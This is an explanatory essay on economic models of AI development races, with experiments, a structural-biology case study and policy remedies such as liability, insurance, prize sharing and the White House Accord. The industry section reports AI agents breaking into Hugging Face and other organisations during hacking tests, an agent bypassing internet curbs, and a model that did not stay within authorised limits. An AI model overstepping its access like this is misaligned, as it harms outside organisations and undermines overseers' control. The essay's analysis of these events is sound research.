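In *Racing to the Precipice*, adding teams usually increases the danger. When nobody knows any team's capability, n teams each choose a safety level of µ/(n × e), or complete safety if that is more than 1. A small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many equal rivals it has. But a team's carelessness can do harm only if that team wins, and its chance of winning is 1/n. A team with more rivals is therefore less likely to suffer from its own carelessness and has less reason to be safe.

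The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these risks when enmity is 1:

| Range of capability µ | Number of teams | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | All are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 10 | 2 | 0% | 1.3% | 9.7% |
| 10 | 5 | 0% | 0.5% | 22% |

When capabilities are public, the gap between the best two teams determines the leader's safety. Adding teams narrows the expected gap, but a third team that is behind both makes no difference. The numbers in the table therefore apply when all the teams' capabilities come from the same range, not when weak imitators join two strong teams.

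Extra teams can reduce the danger when capabilities vary widely and are private. At µ = 10, each of five teams takes less care than each of two would at the same capability, but the best of five is likely to be far enough ahead of the average to choose complete safety. With ten teams, the reduction in care outweighs the benefit of a stronger leader, and the risk rises to 9%.

The winner's safety is also decisive in the example with divided resources. As in Polborn's model, an extra rival reduces how much a little more speed improves a firm's odds of winning. Going from two firms to eight divides that improvement by 2.3 but divides the firm's chance of winning by four, so the expected harm to a firm from its own carelessness shrinks faster than the reward. In Polborn's model, that harm barely shrinks, because a firm that exceeds everyone else's limits endangers itself whether or not it wins.

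The results differ according to these assumptions:

| Assumption | Model | Effect of more firms |
|---|---|---|
| Firms divide a fixed pool of resources | Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | More of the pool goes to speed, and risk rises |
| Each firm brings its own resources, but total hazard at a given speed stays fixed | Gan, main version | Each firm speeds up until it reaches its limit, and risk rises |
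| Each firm brings its own resources and its own hazard | Gan, second version | The contest part peaks at three firms, but total risk rises in the calibrated cases |
| Only the winner's safety counts, and a small cut in safety improves the odds equally for any number of rivals | Armstrong and colleagues | Risk usually rises, but can fall at first if capabilities vary widely and are private |
| Only the loosest limits count, and the prize is no larger than the loss | Polborn | Two firms are the worst case |

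## What experiments and industries show

Researchers have tested only a few of race models' predictions. In experiments, people have played simplified races for small sums of money, and economists have studied an area of science where being first matters and quality is easy to measure. The record of the AI companies is harder to interpret.

### A race that can ruin only the player who hurries

The main experiments use a game from *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019). Two players race to complete a fixed amount of work. A player who ignores safety moves s times as fast as a safe one and avoids the cost of precautions. The first to finish gets a large prize, which the players share if they tie, and each round of work earns a small benefit. A player who ignores safety throughout has a probability p of a setback that wipes out their own earnings. Ignoring safety half the time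 halves this risk.

In Han and colleagues' model, players tend to copy others who earn more rather than calculate their best choice, so it shows which behaviour spreads through a population.

In a short race, the prize is worth far more than the benefits from each round, and it largely decides the outcome. Payoffs are averages per round, so a pair that finishes s times sooner gets s times as much from the same prize. Let the payoff to each of two safe players be 1. Two unsafe players then get s(1 − p) each. If only one player is unsafe, that player wins the whole prize and gets 2s(1 − p), while the safe player gets nothing. This gives two thresholds:

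- Everyone does better if all are safe than if all are unsafe when 1 > s(1 − p), or p > 1 − 1/s.
- Safe behaviour spreads when it earns more in a population split evenly between the two. This requires 1 + 0 > 2s(1 − p) + s(1 − p), or p > 1 − 1/(3s).

If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work, the thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them, all the players would be better off working safely, but unsafe behaviour spreads.

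| Risk of a setback (p) | Payoff if both are unsafe | Payoff to an unsafe player facing a safe one | Better for everyone | What spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.35 | 2.70 | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 60% | 0.60 | 1.20 | Safe | Unsafe |
| 90% | 0.15 | 0.30 | Safe | Safe |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma only between 33% and 67%. Above 67%, a player facing a safe rival does better by being safe too. Unsafe behaviour still spreads up to 78% because a safe player who meets an unsafe one gets nothing.

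Some players in the model start safe and then copy whatever their rival did in the previous round. In a short race, this threat of retaliation doesn't help, because an unsafe rival is half a step ahead after the first round and keeps that lead to the end, however quickly the other player responds.

The lower threshold depends on measuring payoffs per round. If players cared only about their total winnings, finishing sooner would have no value in itself, and they would never be better off if everyone played unsafely. Safe behaviour would then spread whenever the risk exceeded 67%, whatever the speed advantage.

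Han and colleagues also find that the thresholds in a short race stay the same if a setback hits the safe player too, because a safe player facing an unsafe one has already lost the prize and has almost nothing else to lose. A shared setback would matter more if losers kept a valuable stake. With five competitors instead of two, the upper threshold rises from 78% to 94%, because a larger group is more likely to include at least one unsafe player who takes the prize.

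Han and colleagues conclude that regulators may need to encourage risk-taking in long races, where the benefits from each round matter more than the prize. With the paper's example numbers and no monitoring, universal safety is better for the players only if the risk of a setback is above 50%, but the copying strategy beats unsafe play above 25%. Between these thresholds, players are more cautious than is good for them. However, the paper's formula leaves out the setback risk for a copying player who meets an unsafe one, even though the copying player is also unsafe in every round after the first. Including this risk raises the second threshold to 50%, which removes the excess caution. Some would remain with monitoring, because safe players profit when unsafe rivals are caught.

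Who competes with whom can also affect how safely players act. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) reports simulations in which unsafe play is less common under almost all conditions if a few players have many competitors and most have only a few. Arranging the players on a regular grid makes almost no difference.

### People in the same race

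Laboratory studies of technology races predate the current interest in AI. In 2002, Daniel Zizzo published a patent-race experiment in which players competed over repeated rounds with uncertain progress. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* cites it as a rare precedent and adds a choice between safe and unsafe development.

The researchers recruited participants online and matched them in pairs. Each race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. A safe choice earned 1 point if the rival was also safe and 0.6 if not. An unsafe choice earned 2.4 points if the rival was safe and 2 if not. The winner's prize was 100 points, worth £2. The groups differed only in the maximum risk of a setback, which a winner faced after choosing unsafe in every round.

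The table compares their choices with the predictions of an evolutionary model, as reported in *Humans Are More Diverse*. In this version of the model, players strongly favour strategies that earn more.

| Maximum risk | Participants | Unsafe choices from round 2 onward | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98 | 64.0% | 99.2% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% | 98.0% |
| 90% | 138 | 56.4% | 1.9% |

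(The percentages of unsafe choices cover 338 of the 341 participants.)

The researchers had planned to compare the 60% and 90% risk groups and expected less unsafe play at the higher risk, but they found no difference. The model comes close to the participants' behaviour only if its players respond weakly to payoffs. In the best-fitting version, a player has a 62% chance of copying someone they see earning 50 points more, and a 50% chance of copying someone who earns the same.

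People chose the unsafe option more often when the maximum risk was 10%, but this is weak evidence that lower risk was the cause. The researchers added the 10% group after seeing how the first participants behaved. About 69% of that group were from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group. The difference in unsafe choices is not statistically significant in an analysis that controls for nationality, age, sex and willingness to take risks.

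The evidence about falling behind is also weaker than the title suggests. If both players had been safe in the previous round, each step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about 26%. This result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant if the analysis omits the player's first choice (p = 0.113). After making an unsafe choice themselves, leaders were estimated to be slightly more likely to make another. A simpler analysis that ignores these interactions also finds slightly more unsafe play among those ahead.

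The opponent's behaviour predicted unsafe choices more consistently. In the simpler analyses, the odds of an unsafe choice were more than twice as high if the opponent had made one in the previous round. Even this link may not be causal, because both players were responding to earlier events in the race.

Players who are behind also have a reason other than fear to make unsafe choices. Under the rules, only a winner can suffer a setback, so a player who expects to lose can take the higher payoff from unsafe choices without expecting a setback. Weak teams in *Racing to the Precipice* take fewer precautions for a similar reason when each team knows only its own capability.

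The rules give the whole prize to a player who is only slightly ahead, which may also explain why a maximum risk of 90% didn't deter people more. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and one player is always safe. If the other is also always safe, each gets 59 points. If the other is unsafe just once, that player faces only a 10% chance of a setback, otherwise wins the whole prize, and expects about 99 points. Even with a high maximum risk, players therefore have a strong incentive to get slightly ahead. But both have this incentive, and if both are unsafe in every round, each expects less than 7 points.

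### What private risk leaves out

No player in the experiment can ruin another, so it can't show whether people would take more care if their choices also endangered their opponent, or would hurry because they expected the opponent to ruin them both. If a disaster hit both players, losing would also no longer protect a player who is behind.

Researchers would need at least four groups to separate the effect of the contest from that of the hazard externality. Speed would affect the chance of winning in two groups but not in the other two. Within each pair, a setback would hit one player in one group and both players in the other. Gan's calculations suggest that people would be much less careful in the group facing both the contest and the shared loss than in the groups facing only one.

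Existing experiments offer some support for the models' claims about decisiveness. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* summarises earlier research on contests, in which people often took more risk when doing so improved their relative performance, when they had little chance of winning, or when more of the reward went to the winner. Those contests didn't involve a shared disaster.

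### Language models as players

*Humans Are More Diverse*, published in August 2026, compared human play in the same two-player game with 60 records of play from each of seven language models. Over the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe option 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 at 22% and Claude Opus 5 at 33%.

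All of these players faced the same incentives, so the payoffs alone can't explain the differences. When the researchers changed the instructions to describe a company's executive as highly tolerant of risk instead of highly averse to it, unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

It is unclear whether the models understood the game. In a detailed test, a different, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but it updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. A model with these weaknesses could produce a plausible series of moves without weighing the risk against the prize.

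In the study's larger races, GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five. The lack of a steady rise doesn't refute Han and colleagues' prediction that more competitors make safety harder to sustain, because changing the number of players also changed the payoffs and the length of the instructions. The study's researchers call their findings exploratory. The results are more useful as a warning against using language models to stand in for people or companies than as a test of race theory.

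### Rushing to publish protein structures

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules, and compete to publish them first. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) use this field to test whether competition makes researchers hurry and do worse work. Their data come from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that records when teams worked on each structure and how well the result fits the experimental evidence. With these records, they can identify teams that were working on the same structure at the same time, and measure the quality of their work separately from its importance.

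In Hill and Stein's model, a scientist who spends longer on a project improves its quality but is more likely to be beaten to publication. Greater potential raises the rewards for coming first and second in the same proportion, so it would not by itself make anyone hurry. Scientists rush high-potential projects because those projects attract more rivals. This is consistent with Gan's model, in which a prize affects speed only relative to the stake.

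To measure potential, Hill and Stein predict how often other scientists will cite a structure, using only facts that were known before the work began. They then compare structures at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th:

- The high-potential structures were 4 percentage points, or 60%, more likely to be involved in a race.
- Scientists completed them more than two months faster.
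- Their quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

The results changed little after controlling for protein complexity, which addresses the possibility that important proteins are harder to study. An earlier draft by Hill and Stein (2024) also compares human proteins with others. Human proteins attract more competition and are slightly less complex on average, but their structures were more than 0.2 standard deviations lower in quality.

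A stronger check uses structural-genomics groups, which receive US federal funding to study a wide variety of proteins and care less about publishing first. About 20% of their structures ever appear in a journal, compared with more than 80% of other teams' structures. Hill and Stein find that, as potential rises, quality falls more steeply among the teams that compete to publish than in the structural-genomics groups. If difficulty explained the results, the decline should be equally steep in both. The groups may differ in other ways, but this is close to the comparison needed to test race models, between people doing similar work with different rewards for being first.

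Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment with researchers from several fields that randomly varied how competitive a project appeared to be. Researchers who thought they had more competition said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks. Random assignment makes it easier to attribute this difference to competition, but the survey measured what researchers expected to do rather than what they did.

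Scientists rush to publish even though the losers still get much of the reward. A separate study, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025), finds that teams beaten to publication get 21% fewer citations and are less likely to publish in a top journal. In AI race terms, they keep a large stake. A contest can therefore reduce quality even when the winner doesn't take everything.

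Later teams in this field recover most of the lost quality by studying the same structures again, typically with an entirely new experiment. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work, at $120,000 per structure, has cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since the archive began in 1971. Taking more care the first time would have been cheaper. The study supports the claim that rivalry makes people work faster and less carefully, but it can't show what they would do if a mistake could destroy the whole field.

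### Pauses and promises in the AI industry

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company manages the dangers of its most capable models. The company used to promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

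This change fits the models well. In *Racing to the Precipice*, when capabilities are public, a leader takes less care if its lead is small. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of a continuing race, a firm that is level with a racing rival gains no safety by slowing down.

Yet both Anthropic and OpenAI paused some of their work later that year. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI then paused, for two weeks, some of the training that prepares its latest models for release. It also delayed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic's models had also broken into outside organisations during tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had halted external tests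 of hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI announced a broader pause in September. The pause covered other training, testing and use of the company's most capable models whenever they had access to tools, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident it had additional safeguards in place.

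The two companies' leaders also said they supported a slower pace. When Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with its main point and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to admit outside evaluators.

The pauses count against the simplest account of a race, in which every company always does best to press on. They are compatible with several others:

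- **Private harm.** Each company's own systems had broken into other organisations. Such incidents can bring lawsuits, investigations and lost customers, so a company has reason to prevent them even if it ignores every risk to its rivals.
- **New information about danger.** The incidents may have convinced the companies that their systems were riskier than they had thought. A company with a higher estimate of the risk might slow down whether or not it had rivals.
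- **A low cost of waiting.** A short or partial pause may hardly affect a company's position. In Gan's example, waiting a month lowers a company's chance of winning only slightly.
- **Expected restraint by rivals.** A company may be more willing to pause if it thinks others will too. Amodei's essay might have encouraged this in late September, but it came too late to explain the pauses in August.

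We can't separate these explanations using public statements, because several of the possible causes changed within a few weeks at the same two companies. We also can't observe what the companies would have done without competition. They might have paused for longer, or begun the risky work later and never needed to stop. Outsiders see mainly the pauses that companies choose to announce, and can't easily tell whether researchers and computing power moved to other work during a pause.

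Anthropic's policy change is also hard to interpret, because three different motives could have produced its rule about a significant lead. The company may have concluded that pausing alone would not make the world safer, or it may have wanted to protect its revenue. It may also believe, like the would-be saviour in Tan's model, that its own technology is safer than its rivals'.

Records of individual decisions would be more informative. If companies wrote down their estimates of the danger and of their lead over the nearest rival each time they considered a pause, researchers could compare similar incidents with different leads. There would be much better evidence that competition reduces safety if a company paused when it was well ahead but continued at the same estimated risk when the race was close.

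## Remedies that change payoffs or bind every firm

A voluntary pause does not change the payoffs of the race, so a company that pauses may soon find that it would gain by resuming. Governments could instead change the payoffs by making a disaster worse for the firm that causes it or by making victory less valuable. They could also hold every firm to the same speed.

### Making the firm pay

In Tan's model, a shared loss doesn't affect the choice between leading and following, because a firm suffers it either way. A fine that only the leader pays does affect that choice. Suppose the leader pays F if its technology proves unsafe, and the follower gets no share of the prize. The pre-emption threshold becomes

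V = (I + (1 − p)F) / p

Tan shows that the fine F must be 2D to raise the threshold to the planner's level, since the planner counts both firms' losses. In the earlier example, where p is 80%, I is 10 and D is 400, a fine of 800 raises the threshold from 12.5 to 212.5. A smaller fine of 100 still helps, raising it to 37.5.

Tan says that a fine of 2D eliminates the suicide region, but firms would still deploy at a loss. At V = 212.5, a firm expects to lose 80 whether it leads or follows. The fine only ensures that the two firms and whoever collects it break even as a group.

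No firm could pay twice the cost of global ruin, and after the worst disasters no court would be left to collect it. Tan therefore proposes that firms post collateral before deployment, through an escrow account or a catastrophe bond. A firm would lose the collateral if it deployed without an independent safety certificate, whether or not a disaster followed. Because the loss is certain, it can be much smaller than a possible fine and deter just as well. In the example, a certain loss of 160 deters a firm as much as a 20% chance of losing 800. But the scheme depends on a reliable certifier, and Tan concedes that a firm facing total defeat might accept the loss in order to win.

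Choi and colleagues set liability differently because they also count the benefit to consumers. They set it so that the ratio of external harm, which the firm does not pay for, to liability equals the ratio of consumer benefit to profit. Suppose a safe technology earns its maker 100 and gives consumers 50, while an unsafe one does 150 of harm in total. Liability should then be 100, leaving 50 of harm to others. The firm ignores harm and benefit in the same proportion, so if it has no rivals, it makes the choice that is best for society. If it had to pay the full 150, it would be too cautious.

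This rule doesn't stop a race between two firms. Both release early when, for example, profit and liability are each 100, the technology has a 55% chance of being unsafe, risks are shared, the test is perfect and the first-mover share is 90%. As a result, society loses 15 in expectation. Liability would have to exceed about 147 to make waiting the better choice whatever the rival does, but a firm without rivals would then wait too often.

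Choi and colleagues therefore also propose reducing the first-mover advantage and making firms' technologies less alike, for example by supporting open models and giving academic researchers more computing power. In the example, the race stops if the first mover's share is below 61%. They suggest direct, risk-based regulation, such as the EU's AI Act, where these measures are too weak.

### Insurance for firms that can't pay

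Suppose a judgment-proof company worth $1 billion has a 1% chance of causing an accident that would cost $50 billion, and a precaution would halve that chance. The precaution prevents $250 million of expected harm but saves the company only $5 million, because it can't lose more than it owns. If the law required full insurance and the premium matched the risk, the same precaution would cut the premium from $500 million to $250 million.

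Insurance encourages a precaution only if the insurer can see it. Otherwise the premium stays the same, and the company has less reason to be careful than it would without insurance, because the insurer will pay for the harm. Economists call this moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurers prevent more harm than moral hazard causes. Insurers can charge riskier customers more, monitor them, refuse cover or pay for safety research. In other industries, some insurers have enforced safety codes, while others have underpriced risk to gain customers or encouraged customers to comply superficially and hide information.

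For advanced AI, Trout favours a narrow requirement to insure against catastrophes. Ideally, the insurer would be a single specialised mutual, owned by the few large developers it covers. A developer could not meet the requirement with a pure captive, an insurer it owns that covers only its own risks. A single insurer would have no competitors to undercut, but its assets would still be limited, and one disaster could bankrupt it. Trout is affiliated with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which did not fund the research.

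Liability and insurance do not remove the reward for winning. In Gan's calibration, companies that count their rivals' losses in full still run a 33% risk of disaster.

### Sharing the prize

Under a windfall clause, which O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, AI developers promise in advance to give away much of any extremely large profit. Bova and colleagues add such a clause to the model in *Racing to the Precipice*. The winner donates a share τ of the prize, and every team values each unit donated at 1 − d. Enmity, e, then falls to an effective level of

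e × (1 − τ) / (1 − τd)

Suppose one team leads by 0.2, enmity is 1 and d is 0.2. Without a donation clause, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2. If the winner must donate half the prize, effective enmity falls to 0.56 and the leader's safety level rises to 0.36. If the winner must donate 83%, the leader chooses complete safety. Compared with having no clause, the leader's expected payoff rises from 0.2 to 0.83 even after the donation, and the second team's rises from 0 to 0.67.

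The clause works only because the losers value the donations. If every team thought them worthless (d = 1), effective enmity would stay at e however much the winner gave away, because the pledge would reduce the value of a safe win and a safe loss by the same proportion.

In Bova and colleagues' design, the clause takes effect only if every firm signs, so no firm can stay out and benefit from the others' restraint. They find that firms gain from joining in a wide range of cases, especially when the race is dangerous, and rarely want to withdraw once they learn who is ahead. The main weakness is enforcement, since the winner might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

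Sharing the prize also lowers the risk in Gan's model. If the winner had to split half the prize equally among all three companies, the risk would fall from 75% to 49%. Splitting the whole prize would reduce it to 12%, the level that remains when the hazard externality is the only distortion.

Tan's model requires almost equal sharing. The follower's share must be at least

S* = (1 − p)D / (I + 2(1 − p)D)

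for firms to wait until the planner would deploy. With the numbers used above, S* is 47%. A share of 40% raises the pre-emption threshold only to 62.5, far short of 212.5. Deploying costs the leader just 10, so even a small remaining advantage makes it worthwhile to go first. If the shares are equal, neither firm ever prefers to lead. Tan thinks it better to share too much than too little, because society can recover from a delay but not from ruin.

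### Publishing every finding at once

Gan proves that companies would slow to the coordinated pace if each published all its capability findings immediately. They would then all work from the same frontier, so none could get ahead.

A shared frontier would also remove the hazard externality. When three companies work separately, one that delays its own arrival by a month loses r but lowers the industry's hazard by only V/3. With a shared frontier, the same cut in research delays all three by a third of a month, so the company loses only r/3 and still lowers the hazard by V/3. It therefore slows down whenever V is at least r, as it would under a common rule, and the risk falls to 6%.

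Gan gives three reasons why real releases fall short of this:

- They come with a lag, during which the publisher has a head start. In the calibration, each month of head start improves its odds against a rival by about 8%.
- Companies keep some research private, and this research gives them a reason to speed up again.
- Foreign rivals can use the findings too, which the model leaves out.

The proof also assumes that safety effort is fixed. In *Racing to the Precipice*, two teams that know they are equally capable abandon all precautions, because the smallest cut in safety wins the race. If companies could still gain time by skipping tests, publishing their findings might make the race more dangerous.

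### Requiring or subsidising safety

A government could require every company to spend a minimum share of its computing power on safety research. Gan calculates the effect on the three racing companies:

| Share spent on safety | Share racing companies put into capability research | Risk in the race | Risk under a common rule on research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75.0% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 59% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
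| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

The risk falls, but by less than it would if the companies didn't speed up. With more safety research under way, a month's delay removes less danger, so delay is worth less to the companies. At a safety share of 25%, they put everything else into capability research and nothing into serving customers. Gan's model probably exaggerates this response, because its companies earn nothing from serving customers.

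Better safety methods have a similar side effect. If safety research became 25% more productive, the risk would fall from 75% to 63% if the companies kept racing at the same speed. But they respond by raising their research share from 50% to 61%, so the risk falls only to 66%. Faster racing cancels about 26% of the gain, and up to 34% for the larger improvements that Gan tests.

Governments could influence companies through prices instead of a quota. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager study compute prices and safety subsidies in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023). As a rough guide, Gan's figures put the risk at 66% if a higher price for computing power led every company to halve its capability research to 25% and leave safety research unchanged. But a higher price also makes safety research more expensive, so a government might have to subsidise it. A safety subsidy would help most in a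 race if it reduced the time that precautions take, since repaying a firm's costs would not fully compensate it for falling behind.

### One careful firm or a rule for all

Gan also calculates what happens if one of the three companies slows down and the other two respond as suits them best.

| Research share of the restrained company | Rivals' research share | Risk | Risk if all three adopt the lower share |
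|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

One company's restraint achieves 27% to 30% of what the same limit would achieve if applied to all three. Under Gan's formula, the restrained company's chance of winning in the last row falls from a third to about 1%.

When one company slows down, it has two opposing effects on its rivals. Each rival is more likely to win, so it has more to lose in a disaster. But extra speed also improves its odds more, because the contest is now mainly between two companies. For a small slowdown, these effects cancel out at Gan's prize-to-stake ratio of three. With a larger prize, the rivals slow down, and with a smaller one, they speed up. If one company practically drops out, the first effect is slightly stronger in the calibration, and the hazard reduction the rivals require to accept a month's delay falls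 from about 8.3% to 7.5%.

UChicago Harris reports that in a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, if one firm credibly commits to slower and safer development, its competitors should slow down too, and all of the firms can be better off.

The earlier invented example of an industry with 12 units of resources shows how this can happen. Two firms each put 53% of their resources into speed, and the risk is 27%. If one commits to 45%, the other's best response is 51%, and the risk falls to 24%. Both firms' expected payoffs rise from 20.2, the committed firm's to 20.7 and its rival's to 23.5. The rival slows down because being in the race is worth more when its competitor is slower and safer, so it has less reason to end the race quickly. In this example, restraint has no other effect that pushes the rival to speed up.

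Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues compare a commitment by one firm with no commitment, while Gan compares it with a rule for every firm. In the two-firm example, the best common rule would limit both firms to 22% and cut the risk to 11%. The single commitment achieves only about a sixth of that reduction. Each firm's payoff under the rule would be 28.3, so a firm may support regulation out of self-interest. Bueno de Mesquita makes this point about AI leaders who call for regulation while investing billions in development.

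A common rule needs enforcement because a firm gains by breaking it. Suppose Gan's three companies have agreed to a research share of 0.06%, and one secretly returns to 50%. By the model's formulas, that company wins 96% of the time and raises its expected payoff by about 40%, while the risk to all three rises from 6% to 39%. A voluntary pledge would therefore not last in this model, although firms that can see and respond to each other's moves may sustain one, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

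### Fewer firms, or a public one

Governments can also change who is in the race. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that risk rises when more firms divide the same resources, which is an argument for mergers. The main version of Gan's model gives a similar result. But in the model Polborn published separately in 2025, where the loosest limits determine the risk, risk is highest with two firms if the prize is no larger than the loss. A merger that left two firms could therefore increase the risk.

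In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, extra resources make firms safer when the market is below a critical size, so limiting computing power in such a market can make firms less safe. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, but nobody knows what the critical size is for AI.

The same paper supports a public developer that puts safety before speed. UChicago Harris describes two benefits, a safer route to the technology and more cautious private competitors. The second depends on what the private firms gain from the public developer's success. Suppose a public developer with six units of its own joins the two firms in the example and puts only 20% into speed. If the firms gain nothing from its success, they treat it as another rival and raise their own speed share from 53% to 56%. The overall risk still falls from 27% to 25% because the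 public developer sometimes wins. If its safe success is instead worth 50 to each firm, they lower their speed share to 51%, and the risk falls to 23%.

In general, firms become more cautious if they would rather see the public developer succeed than carry on racing. In a crowded market, where they expect to lose by racing, they may prefer this even if they get no share of its success. In a small market, the public developer may have to share its technology to make them prefer this.

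### The cost to consumers

Slower development delays the technology's benefits, and a merger may also raise prices. Gan's model has no prices or customer demand, so it can't show whether consumers gain overall from a common rule. In the model, the rule delays arrival by 51 months and raises the chance of avoiding disaster from 25% to 94%. If consumers benefit only once the technology arrives and would lose that benefit in a disaster, a rough calculation suggests they would prefer the rule unless they discount the future by more than about 2.6% a month. They would prefer the race if a disaster harmed only the companies, and they would have less reason to accept the delay if the danger were much lower to begin with.

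Competition law is another obstacle, because an agreement among rivals to delay better products can resemble a cartel. US Department of Justice guidance already evaluates some joint research and standard-setting under a "rule of reason", which weighs an arrangement's benefits against its harm to competition. Gan's results support treating agreements on safety standards and research speed separately from agreements on prices or output, but they do not show that an antitrust exemption would be harmless.

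### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to four layers of oversight:

- internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, meaning whether they pursue the goals their developers intend
- an internal team that checks that the controls work
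- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent board committee that oversees the results

The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and sets no limit on speed, though it includes the possibility that governments may later write these steps into law. Gan concludes that it would not slow the race, because each company would gain as much from speeding up as before. The companies would still put 50% of their computing power into research. A law that required the four layers would still leave each company free to choose its speed.

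The audits could still reduce risk if they led companies to do more safety research. Even if audits raised every company's safety share from 5% to 25%, Gan's estimate of the risk would be 53.6%, the same as under a quota.

This conclusion assumes that audits don't affect speed directly. They might if an auditor's findings persuaded a company that its system was more dangerous than it had thought, or if the board committee could halt a training run. Audits could also help companies slow down together by showing each what its rivals were doing, but the accord doesn't require companies to publish the results.

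The signatories also plan to meet regularly to set safety standards, which may itself raise antitrust concerns, according to a 7 October client alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring that Gan cites. Gan's November 2026 paper describes the accord in its original form, which had no penalties and no limit on speed.
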